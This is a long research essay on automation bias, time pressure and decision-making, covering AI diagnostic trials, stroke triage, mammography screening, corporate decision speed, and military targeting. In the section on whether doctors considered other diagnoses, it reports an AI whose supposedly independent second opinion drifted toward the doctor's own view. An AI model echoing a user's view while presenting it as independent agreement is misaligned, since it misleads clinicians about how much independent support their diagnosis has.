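An AI that suggests diagnoses directly addresses the higher-level question. The best recent test of bad advice took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants chose to consult the advice.

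Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. Their training in evaluating AI output did not fully protect them.

Both groups had the same 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case, so faster work cannot explain the gap between them. The gap is evidence of automation bias. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

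Average accuracy can conceal this kind of harm. As a rough illustration, suppose doctors score 75% alone, 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in one case in twenty, their average rises to 83.6%, but patients whose cases the AI gets wrong would have been much better off with an unaided doctor. The average would fall below 75% only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time.

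In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

Doctors were much more likely to abandon a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because people who find an answer convincing may also be readier to see support for it in the sources. Still, checking references is what cautious users should do, and here the doctors who checked were often misled.

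Pathologists did better in a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of a reader being harmed by adopting an AI error, about one for every ten wrong predictions. The pathologists could compare the prediction with the tissue in front of them, which may be easier than judging whether a citation supports a paragraph of advice.

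### What happened to the time

AI advice doesn't always make doctors faster. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and took 519 seconds a case, while those without it scored 74% and took 565 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, shortened the time per case and left accuracy unchanged.

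These results fit the idea that an adviser can either replace thought or prompt it. Doctors who question the tool's advice spend more time and may get better answers, while those who use it as a shortcut save time and do about as well as before. But three results are weak evidence of a pattern, especially because the trials used different tools, tasks and doctors.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. The seventy American doctors worked on up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's.

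| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% | not compared |
| AI's opinion first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI's opinion second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not compared |

The two arrangements with AI did not differ significantly in overall score or time, but doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This result does not fit the common advice that people should always think before they look at the AI's answer. It may hold only when the AI is accurate. Doctors can benefit from being influenced by an AI that scores 87%, but the result could reverse with one that is wrong in half the cases, as in the Pakistani trial.

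Some of the second-opinion group's gain may also have come from looking at the cases twice. The 75% baseline came from its members' first answers, which they revised after seeing the AI's output. A group that reconsidered the cases without AI would have shown how much of the seven-point improvement came from the second look alone.

### Did doctors consider other diagnoses?

In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it went second, after receiving the doctor's answers. Its recommended next steps overlapped completely with the doctor's in 24% of cases when it went first and 52% when it went second.

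The sample is small, at 29 cases for each arrangement, but the difference is very large. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but its answers tended towards what the doctor already thought. This is diagnostic momentum, with the AI in the place of the next clinician. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may take the AI's answer as independent agreement when it mostly repeats the doctor's own view.

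Some trials score doctors on whether their lists of possible diagnoses include the right one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors named the correct diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. Giving doctors a list of alternatives may help less. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors whose AI advice came as a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, with a margin of error from four points worse to nine points better.

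A list on an answer sheet is also an imperfect measure of reconsideration. When researchers ask for several diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, every doctor considers alternatives, including those who would have stopped at their first idea on a busy ward. Premature closure is partly a failure to look for alternatives without being prompted.

Evidence from ordinary practice is cruder. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites a study of 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians could see an AI's ranked list of diagnoses. They chose its top diagnosis 60.9% of the time, another on the list 23.3% of the time, and something else in the remaining 15.8%. Clinicians did not follow the AI blindly, but these figures do not show how much it influenced them. Most primary care is for common complaints, where doctor and AI would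 agree anyway, and nobody knows what the doctors would have chosen without the list. A better test would compare how often doctors changed a working diagnosis during a hospital stay, and how long wrong diagnoses lasted, before and after their hospital adopted AI.

### Stroke, where minutes matter

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, the patient loses about 1.9 million nerve cells a minute, according to a widely used estimate by the neurologist Jeffrey Saver. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a tube threaded up from the groin or wrist, and the sooner they do, the better patients recover. First, someone has to read the scan, recognise the blockage and contact a specialist team, which may be at home or in another hospital.

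AI stroke triage shortens this chain. The software examines the scan as soon as it is ready, and if it finds signs of a blocked artery, it sends an alert and the images to the whole team's phones. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested such a system at four Houston stroke centres, switching it on at different times in random order. Among 243 patients, it cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes. By Saver's estimate, that saves roughly 21 million nerve cells per patient.

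Most of the time saved had been spent waiting and telephoning. Doctors still look at the scan themselves and decide whether to operate, but they can start sooner. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a few specialists' time. If the software misses a clot, the scan still goes through the ordinary process, so the patient should be no worse off than before. But if staff come to see the lack of an alert as reassuring, the software would slow down care for the patients whose clots it misses.

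The target of giving antibiotics within four hours had a similar rationale, and for some patients with severe infections it was surely right. But whereas a stroke alert brings in experts to examine the evidence, the antibiotic target encouraged clinicians to start treatment before they had the evidence, and the treatment could then obscure it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast screening examination. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this system or to one in which AI scored each examination for risk. In the AI group, most examinations went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

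Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, which is close to what simple arithmetic gives. If two people read every examination, screening 100 women takes 200 readings. It takes 110, or 45% fewer, if two people read only the riskiest ten and one person reads the other 90.

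Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers is not always good. A fall in interval cancers, which women or their doctors discover between screenings, is a better sign. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives strong evidence that radiologists can do far less reading without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that women are healthier as a result.

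Screening has advantages that an emergency department lacks. Radiologists look for the same disease in every woman, so they don't have to consider whether they should be looking for something else. Doctors confirm a suspected cancer with further tests, such as a biopsy, before treating it. Many missed cancers are eventually diagnosed, so researchers can count them, whereas a hospital's score did not reflect unnecessary courses of antibiotics. Health authorities make the higher-level judgements about screening, such as which women to invite and how often, and they can take months to do so however quickly radiologists read the images.

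### More patients or harder cases

The Swedish system directs attention to difficult cases by keeping a second reader only for the riskiest examinations. This does not determine how radiologists use the time saved. A 44% cut removes about 44,000 readings for every 50,000 women, or more than 700 hours at a minute each. A hospital could use those hours for biopsies and women with unclear results, invite more women, or employ fewer radiologists. Any of these might be defensible, especially where radiologists are scarce, but only the first gives doctors more time with the hard cases.

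Diagnostic advice saves less time. If the 46 seconds saved per case in the 2024 trial were real, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day would gain about fifteen minutes. She could use that time to reconsider a patient whose test results don't fit the diagnosis, or to see one more patient. The trial cannot show which she would choose, because it used written cases and no patients were waiting. If her clinic pays by the appointment, she has a clear financial reason to see the extra patient.

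## Fast decisions in companies

Company executives can usually choose how long to spend on a big decision, while a doctor with a full waiting room often cannot. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), the best-known study of whether companies that take longer choose better, compared eight makers of small computers. Those that decided fastest used more information than the slow ones, considered more options and performed better. This is the opposite of what we would expect if haste harmed higher-level judgement.

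### Eight computer companies

Eisenhardt's team studied the companies in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and the arrival of IBM were changing the market quickly. At each company the researchers chose one or two major decisions, such as whether to form an alliance or launch a product. These were higher-level judgements because they determined what everyone else in the company would work on. The team interviewed every top executive, usually for at least 90 minutes, and asked mainly about events and dates. They counted a decision as starting with the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, and ending when the company committed to act. The company names are pseudonyms.

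| Company | Decision | Months taken | Options considered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Alliance | 3 | 4 | Sales rose 50% |
| Forefront | New product | 2 | 3 | Sales tripled |
| Promise | Strategy | 4 | 3 | Sales rose 500%, losses shrank |
| Triumph | Strategy, then new product | 1.5 each | 4, then 2 | Sales rose 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy, then how | 12, then 6 | 2 each time | New chief executive, sales rose 50% |
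| Neutron | Alliance | 12 | 2 | Went bankrupt |
| Alpha | New product | 12 | 2 | Sales fell 1%, made a profit |
| Presidential | New product | 18 | 2 | Sales fell 30% |

Executives at the four fast companies checked figures such as orders, stock and cash every day or week. They also held two or three operations meetings a week, while three of the four slow companies held at most one. Eisenhardt suggests that following routine business this closely trained the executives' intuition, so they could interpret new problems quickly. Triumph, one of the fast companies, also held regular forums where junior employees told senior executives what was going wrong.

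This seems to conflict with the idea that routine business crowds out thought about aims, since the executives who paid the most attention to routine business ran the more successful companies. But reading about routine decisions takes much less time than making them. A page of sales figures takes no longer to read after sales triple, but a chief who receives 120 proposals a day instead of 40 has three times as many to review.

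### Why more options took less time

Eisenhardt found that executives could judge options faster when they compared several side by side, much as people find it hard to choose a car after seeing only one. These executives were also less attached to any single plan, and had another ready if it failed. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while exploring a bank loan, venture capital and a sale of shares. When its preferred partner withdrew, the company quickly made a deal with its second choice. Presidential spent nine months on one plan for a product, and when that plan collapsed, it needed another five months to find a replacement.

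The fast companies had a common way of ending arguments. Everyone had a say and the team tried to agree, but if it could not, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose department was most affected. The fast companies did not save time by avoiding arguments. Eisenhardt found no pattern linking the amount of conflict to speed, and executives at Promise sometimes proposed options they did not believe in so that the team would discuss them. Each fast company also had at least one experienced adviser with whom the chief executive could discuss ideas. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years.

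Some of the slow companies treated dissent worse. Presidential waited for everyone to agree, which one executive said "gave everyone veto power", and the argument ended only after several opponents of one plan had left the company. Omicron also reached agreement only after its main dissenter had left. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and his team rejected it when he finally presented it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he consulted no one and chose a different product, which nobody had seriously analysed.

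### When speed pays

The link between speed and success is the weakest part of the study, and Eisenhardt herself calls the evidence "tenuous". She studied only eight companies. Sales at all four fast ones were already rising before the study, while sales at the slow ones were flat or falling. Growth may itself make decisions easier, because a company with money to spare can fund two rival projects instead of choosing between them. Promise's 500% growth also started from sales of only about $1 million, when its losses were nearly thirteen times its sales.

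Omicron is better evidence that speed itself helped, because the same company can be compared before and after its decisions got faster. A new chief executive sped them up, and the company became profitable within his first year. But he also made other changes, so faster decisions may not explain all of the improvement.

Judge and Miller extended Eisenhardt's work in 1991. They found that companies that considered many options at once decided faster in every setting, but that faster decisions were associated with better performance only in fast-moving industries. This fits the computer companies, where a product could be out of date before a slow team approved it. In a market that changes little from year to year, a company has less to gain by deciding in three months instead of twelve.

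But a fast-moving market may not be enough to make quicker decisions better. In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees, asking about one major decision at each. One executive described how quickly the firm had decided and what its market was like, and a second rated how well the decision had achieved its aims. In fast-changing markets, quicker decisions turned out better where there was plenty of room to grow, but worse where the market was so hostile that one mistake could ruin the firm. In slow-moving markets, speed made no clear difference.

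Shepherd and colleagues attribute this to whether a firm can afford to correct its mistakes. A company with $10 million in the bank can lose $2 million on a hasty product and try four more times. A company with $2 million cannot try again, so it should check its first choice more carefully. Demand for small computers grew by more than 10% a year during Eisenhardt's study, which may have given the fast companies she studied more chances to recover from bad choices.

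The survey relied on memory, and executives may remember a failed decision as rushed because it failed. Asking two people at each firm reduces this problem but does not remove it, since both probably knew how the decision had turned out. The survey also measured a decision's success by whether it met its aims, so a firm that quickly and successfully opened ten shops would score well even if it should have been selling online.

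### The speed trap

In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) studied an Internet start-up for 19 months. They argue that the need for speed, which people usually attribute to markets and competitors, can also come from the company itself, because its past emphasis on speed makes later decisions more urgent. Shepherd and colleagues summarise the case as a growing cycle of rapid decisions that ended in bankruptcy.

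The company appears to be Versity.com, which Leslie Perlow also observed for 19 months and described in a later book. According to the Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003), four University of Michigan students started it in 1999 to publish free lecture notes online and sell advertising beside them. They raised $875,000 from family and early investors, and then venture capital. Professional managers arrived, and the company moved to Silicon Valley, bought a competitor and was then bought. The new owner moved it to San Diego, and three months later it filed for bankruptcy.

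People at Versity kept their disagreements from one another but told Perlow about them. The chief executive never fully explained his worries about competitors or about whether the business was ethical, although professors objected to companies selling notes on their lectures. The founders never confronted him with their suspicions about why he wanted to sell the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work* adds that the leaders avoided honestly discussing even the company's core purpose.

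This history suggests how the loop could work. The founders believe the first company into the market will win, so they decide quickly. Objections would delay the decision, so people keep them to themselves. The company then hires staff, signs contracts and makes promises to investors without dealing with the problem someone had noticed. The problem grows, and the commitments bring deadlines and bills. The company now has less time, so the next objection seems even more of a nuisance.

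A hasty spending decision can leave a company less time to think about later ones. Suppose a start-up has $6 million and spends $500,000 a month, so it can survive for a year. It doubles its staff without much discussion, which doubles its spending and leaves it six months. Spending three months rethinking the business would have taken a quarter of its remaining time before the hiring, and now takes half. Executives who then say they have no time to think are right, but only because of their own earlier decision. Sutton and Rao, in *The Wisdom of Slowing Down*, describe a similar build-up of "organizational debt", the compromises a growing company makes to get things done and has to fix later.

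Versity's failure probably had causes other than speed. Perlow thinks it unlikely that silence alone destroyed the company, since the dotcom bubble burst at about the same time. People she interviewed in shops, charities and the armed forces also kept quiet about disagreements, so speed may have strengthened a habit that exists in slower organisations too.

### Fast because people argued, or fast because they didn't

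The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of speed. Eisenhardt measured how many months a decision took, and her fast teams finished early partly because they had compared several options and knew how to settle disagreements. At Versity, people treated speed as a goal and gave up debate to achieve it. Eisenhardt warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive could lead to "fatal errors". The closest case to Versity in her study is the last-minute choice at Alpha, one of her slow companies.

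This appealing explanation was made after the outcomes were known. A researcher who had interviewed Versity's leaders when it was worth $125 million might have described another fast and successful company. Eisenhardt followed her companies for only about a year after the study. She also relied mostly on what executives remembered, whereas Perlow was there as events happened and heard what people would not tell their colleagues. Executives at a growing company may well remember their arguments as more open than they were. To settle the matter, someone would need to follow both kinds of company as they make decisions and count the options and objections that come up.

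Some evidence suggests that urging people to hurry does harm even when they have time. Sutton and Rao report that Dana Kanze of London Business School and her colleagues tracked 559 American franchise companies over ten years. The 148 companies fined for discrimination or harassment used many more words such as "fast" and "hurry" in their mission statements than the others did. Mission statements are a crude guide to how a company works, and hurried companies may differ from others in many ways.

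Kanze's team therefore also ran an experiment in which 717 people each played the manager of a franchise. Some read a mission statement stressing urgent action, and others read one stressing careful thought. The urgent group had four times the odds of behaving unethically, for instance by discriminating against a 61-year-old job applicant. If one in ten people would behave unethically after reading the careful statement, about three in ten would after reading the urgent one. The experiment varied the message but not the deadline, so it suggests that leaders can discourage reflection without reducing the time for it.

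### Competing accounts of the past

*Temporal Work in Strategy Making* (Kaplan and Orlikowski, 2013) examines decisions about what a company should do after its market had collapsed. Kaplan and Orlikowski observed a large maker of communications equipment, which they call CommCorp, in 2002. It had been a leading producer of fibre-optic technology, but the end of the Internet boom had brought slow sales and layoffs. They followed five project teams, each drawn from departments such as engineering and marketing, that were working out what technology CommCorp should pursue next.

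The managers disagreed not only about the future but also about what was at stake in the present and even what had happened in the past. To see why the past mattered, suppose one manager believes the company grew because it had the best engineers, so it should keep improving its fibre optics until demand returns. Another believes it grew because telephone companies were buying far more equipment than they needed, so demand may never return. A better sales forecast would not settle this, because each manager would interpret it using a different explanation of the boom.

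Kaplan and Orlikowski call the effort to resolve such differences "temporal work". A team could act only once it had an account linking past, present and future that was coherent, plausible and acceptable to the people involved. A breakdown in that account could stall the project, but it could also prompt people to look for a new interpretation. The more intensely a team did temporal work, the further its strategy tended to depart from what CommCorp was already doing.

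This is some of the closest evidence on reframing in companies, but it comes from five projects in one company. Causation could also run the other way, because a team that wants something radical has more to explain and will need to argue for longer. A bigger change is also not always a better one. Kaplan and Orlikowski did not compare fast projects with slow ones, so their study shows that reframing takes effort, but not that speed reduces reframing.

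If reframing does depend on this work, software that produces forecasts faster will help with only part of it. Omicron spent about six months forecasting technical trends and still struggled to choose a direction. If a program had done the forecast in an afternoon, the executives would have had about six more months to argue about what it meant, but they could also have ordered a new forecast every week and never had that argument.

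### Facts that only one person knows

Dissent is especially valuable when each person in a meeting knows something the others don't. Suppose three managers have to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A has three advantages, and all three managers know about all of them. Supplier B has six, but each manager knows about only two, which the others don't know about. Each manager therefore prefers A. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that B has twice as many advantages.

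| | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to each manager | 3 | 2 |
| Known to the three together | 3 | 6 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In a quick vote, all three managers would choose the wrong supplier, and none would have an objection to raise. If each point takes two minutes to explain, the managers need 18 minutes to hear all nine, and in a ten-minute meeting they hear only five. Points for A are more likely to come up because any of the managers can raise them, while only one manager can raise each point for B. If the first three points are about A, the group will hear only two about B and choose the wrong supplier.

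A short meeting can still work if the chair asks each manager for something the others may not know. The group can then hear all six points for B in twelve minutes. Eisenhardt's fast teams did something similar when they consulted every executive before the chief executive decided. A longer meeting can fail if people spend the extra time repeating what everyone already knows. The example suggests a deadline harms a group mostly when people begin with what they agree on.

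An AI assistant could help by collecting each manager's information beforehand and listing the facts that only one of them knows. But it could make the problem worse if all three managers ask it about the suppliers, because they may arrive with the same summary and take each other's agreement as confirmation.

### Accepting an AI's answer

People may also stop looking for what they don't know once an AI gives them an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own. They distinguish it from using a tool for one step while still thinking the problem through, as an accountant does with a calculator. Their three experiments and an additional online sample involved 1,372 people.

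Participants answered seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a famous example of the type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants who had AI could ask a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

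In the first experiment, people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times in five. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without AI, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

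Counting both right and wrong advice, participants with the chatbot scored about 51%, compared with 46% for those without it. As with doctors who use AI advice, the higher average doesn't show the harm done when the AI was wrong.

### Thirty seconds a puzzle

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle and others as long as they wanted. On a puzzle without chatbot access, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Accurate advice more than made up for the loss. When the chatbot was set to be accurate, people under the time limit who used it at least twice got 71.3% right. The benefit is large, though these people chose to use the chatbot and so may have differed from the rest.

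Time pressure did not clearly make people more trusting of the chatbot. Those with 30 seconds opened it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without a limit, and the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often. Pressure did more to stop people from correcting the AI. Across the experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer worked out the right one themselves about three-quarters of the time. With 30 seconds, they did so less than a third of the time, though some may have run out of time before typing an answer.

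An executive who feels that a plan is wrong may be in a similar position. She could work out a better plan in an hour, but in five minutes she can only say that she doesn't like this one, and her colleagues can easily overrule that objection. Reframing is harder than rejecting an answer because it also requires a better question, so time pressure could affect it more. The experiment cannot test this because the participants worked alone and couldn't change the puzzle.

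In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still accepted more than half of it. They also became slightly more likely to accept right advice, so they were checking the AI more carefully and not simply rejecting more of what it said. The experiment introduced money and feedback together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

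Companies would find it hard to get feedback this quickly on their biggest decisions. A programmer can learn within minutes that her code fails a test, but a board that approves a new factory may wait five years to find out whether it was a mistake. If people check AI advice mainly when they expect any mistake to show up soon, they will check it least on their biggest decisions.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. That is reasonable as a warning, but solving puzzles with one right answer is very different from managing a company. Shaw says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon", not a full picture of how people use AI. Current models would also rarely get these puzzles wrong unless someone told them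 to. Shaw and Nave accept that people who follow an AI that is usually right may be making a sensible choice.

In a related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. In a company, this may matter more than a wrong answer to a puzzle, because saying "I don't know" often prompts a team to postpone a decision, ask someone else or notice that the question makes no sense. However, the researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong and have not tested whether advice that is usually right has the same effect.

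### What people do with the saved time

None of these experiments show what happens when people save hours at work, and the best field evidence is mixed. In Dillon and colleagues' trial of AI assistants, regular users spent less time on email and had more uninterrupted time. Employees at the company Ye observed instead filled the time they saved with more tasks.

Uninterrupted time helps a person think alone, but Eisenhardt's executives and the teams at CommCorp changed direction by arguing with one another. If five executives each save three hours a week at different times, they gain fifteen hours between them but no extra time together. Someone has to schedule a meeting for all five and use it to discuss the company's direction, not the extra work that the AI has made possible. Meeting time did not change in the trial, which suggests that the saved hours did not automatically become shared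 ones.

Software companies have the same problem in code review, where one programmer checks another's changes before they become part of a product. The reviewer is often the last person who can ask whether anyone needs a new feature. Xu and colleagues counted reviews and Yu and colleagues counted comments, but we can't tell from either count whether reviewers stopped asking that question. A comment that corrects a variable's name counts the same as one that asks why the team is building the feature.

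Researchers could read a sample of code review comments from before and after a team adopted AI and count how many questioned the purpose of a change. If that number fell while corrections of detail held steady, that would be good evidence of crowding out. If both fell because AI had started to catch the small errors, the reviewers might have lost nothing important. They might have moved the larger questions to a meeting before anyone wrote the code, which would be a better place for them.

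AI could also affect the judgement of future executives by changing what junior staff learn. Eisenhardt attributed good judgement partly to constant contact with routine work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. It contrasts generative AI with calculators and spreadsheets, which sped up narrow tasks but left the reasoning to the student. Shaw and Nave cite a similar finding that trained doctors performed endoscopy worse without AI after they had repeatedly relied on it.

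If junior managers lose skill in the same way, a company might not notice for years, because its current leaders learned the work before AI could do it. But managers, unlike students, learn from results as well as exercises. A junior analyst may learn more from working on ten deals a year with AI than on three without it, if she has to explain each recommendation herself and later finds out how the deal turned out.

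## What an AI adviser should do about speed

An AI adviser is a system that informs or recommends while a person decides. How it presents its advice partly determines whether a junior analyst learns from her deals, or whether a reviewer remembers to ask why a feature is needed. The adviser can show one answer or several, answer at once or wait for the user's own view, and point out what a faster process will displace or leave that for someone else to notice.

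### The triage trap

Talbert, the Army Reserve officer who wrote about the Patriot crews, uses "triage trap" for a process in which AI determines which options reach a commander before anyone has weighed them. A commander with automation bias sees three possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, while a commander in the triage trap sees only one target. Telling her to distrust the machine does little good, because she can reject the target on her screen and still never learn about the other two.

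Talbert saw a small version of this while playing on the enemy side in a training exercise. His team's AI was watching hotel cameras for a man, who slipped out of a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down. The system gave that camera low priority and showed better matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The team could recover because it still had the footage the system had ranked low.

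His most important safeguard requires systems to show competing interpretations, alternative targets or uncertainty, even though this takes longer. It is the only one of his proposals that deals with the trap directly, because the others help people judge a target they can already see.

One proposal is to separate the person who finds a target from the person who authorises the strike. This takes more staff and adds delay, so the proposal for small units is a short break or a second check instead. The targeting error that led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade got past several reviewers who relied on one another's work. The person who authorises a strike therefore probably needs separate evidence too.

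Another safeguard is to hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, because an analyst who sees a figure such as 98% may accept the recommendation before looking at the photograph. Talbert concedes that this has drawbacks and recommends it only for selected decisions. It may also be too weak, since the analyst still sees the recommendation. He adds that questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because people will approve if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five.

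Finally, before authorising a strike, the person responsible would state in one plain sentence why the target meets the criteria now, and would pause if they could not. Talbert warns that this can become a ritual, especially under commanders who punish hesitation. AI makes the ritual easier, because a busy officer can have it write all 120 sentences.

Talbert does not test these safeguards. He thinks some would be impractical in small units and harmful when a crew has seconds to stop a missile, and he expects people under pressure to work around them. He would therefore concentrate them on irreversible decisions.

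### Plans that look finished

A commander who sees several options may still miss the choice that matters, which is what to put first. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) warns that AI makes balanced, coherent plans so easy to produce that a staff can present one before anyone has made that choice. Suppose a plan divides 100 aircraft equally among five objectives, including defending a port that needs 60. The port gets only 20, so a commander who signs the plan has given up the port without deciding to.

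Staff at U.S. Forces Japan used Claude and other models to plan the command's future. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often all at once. When the planners used AI to define its purpose, each version organised the work neatly but neglected one of the command's roles. New versions took so little time that the planners could produce several and compare where each failed. They eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single purpose and accept three roles with separate missions.

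In this case, faster drafting seems to have helped the planners reframe a problem, because they spent the saved time questioning the frame. But this is one planner's account of one command, and they might have reached the same view without AI. Denzel has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He wants them to present several AI framings and explain where each one fails.

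Persuasive writing can make a bad recommendation harder to spot. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when the predictions came with explanations, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Much of the added reliance was on questions where the AI was wrong.

### Experiments on deliberate friction

Researchers have tested several ways to make people think before they accept AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right answer three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

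When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once got 8% of the answers right. Friction raised this to 27%, but people without AI got 49%. Across all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well, at 56% and 57%. These figures imply that friction lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. People rated the versions with friction as more complex, and those who liked a version more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

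In the second experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, some with countdown timers on the screen and some without. A second-best medicine counts as half right in the average score.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
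| AI's advice first, no timers | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first, no timers | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| AI's advice first, timers | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, timers | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With timers, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per proposal and made people much less likely to follow bad advice, but it barely changed their average score. For someone reviewing 120 proposals a day, that adds 28 minutes. The extra time is probably worthwhile for an organisation that fears a rare disaster, but it might not be for one that cares only about its average. When the advice came first, the timers made people follow bad advice more often, an effect Shaw and Nave did not clearly find with their puzzles. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it was removed.

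A pause may help more when people have something to examine during it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who trusted the AI highly had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice, and they became more accurate and less reliant on bad advice. When trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice did not help. But the two pauses were used at different levels of trust, which could also explain the difference.

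Recent results conflict on whether people should answer before seeing an AI's answer. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues chose better final diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's opinion first, and at least 96% enjoyed using it in either order. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found the opposite with 130 people and two famous puzzles. People without AI got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who could answer first got 67%. ChatGPT was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether people resisted bad advice. Those who could answer first consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as those who had it from the start, which probably explains much of their success.

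Friction can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of friction did not reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which friction made automation bias worse.

Most of these experiments gave people one answer to accept or reject. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came closer to testing higher-level judgement. They had 214 people review an AI's plans for pieces of writing. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind each step, and others had to say how the result would change if a step were different. Those who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered what-if questions, though users found the what-if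 questions more helpful.

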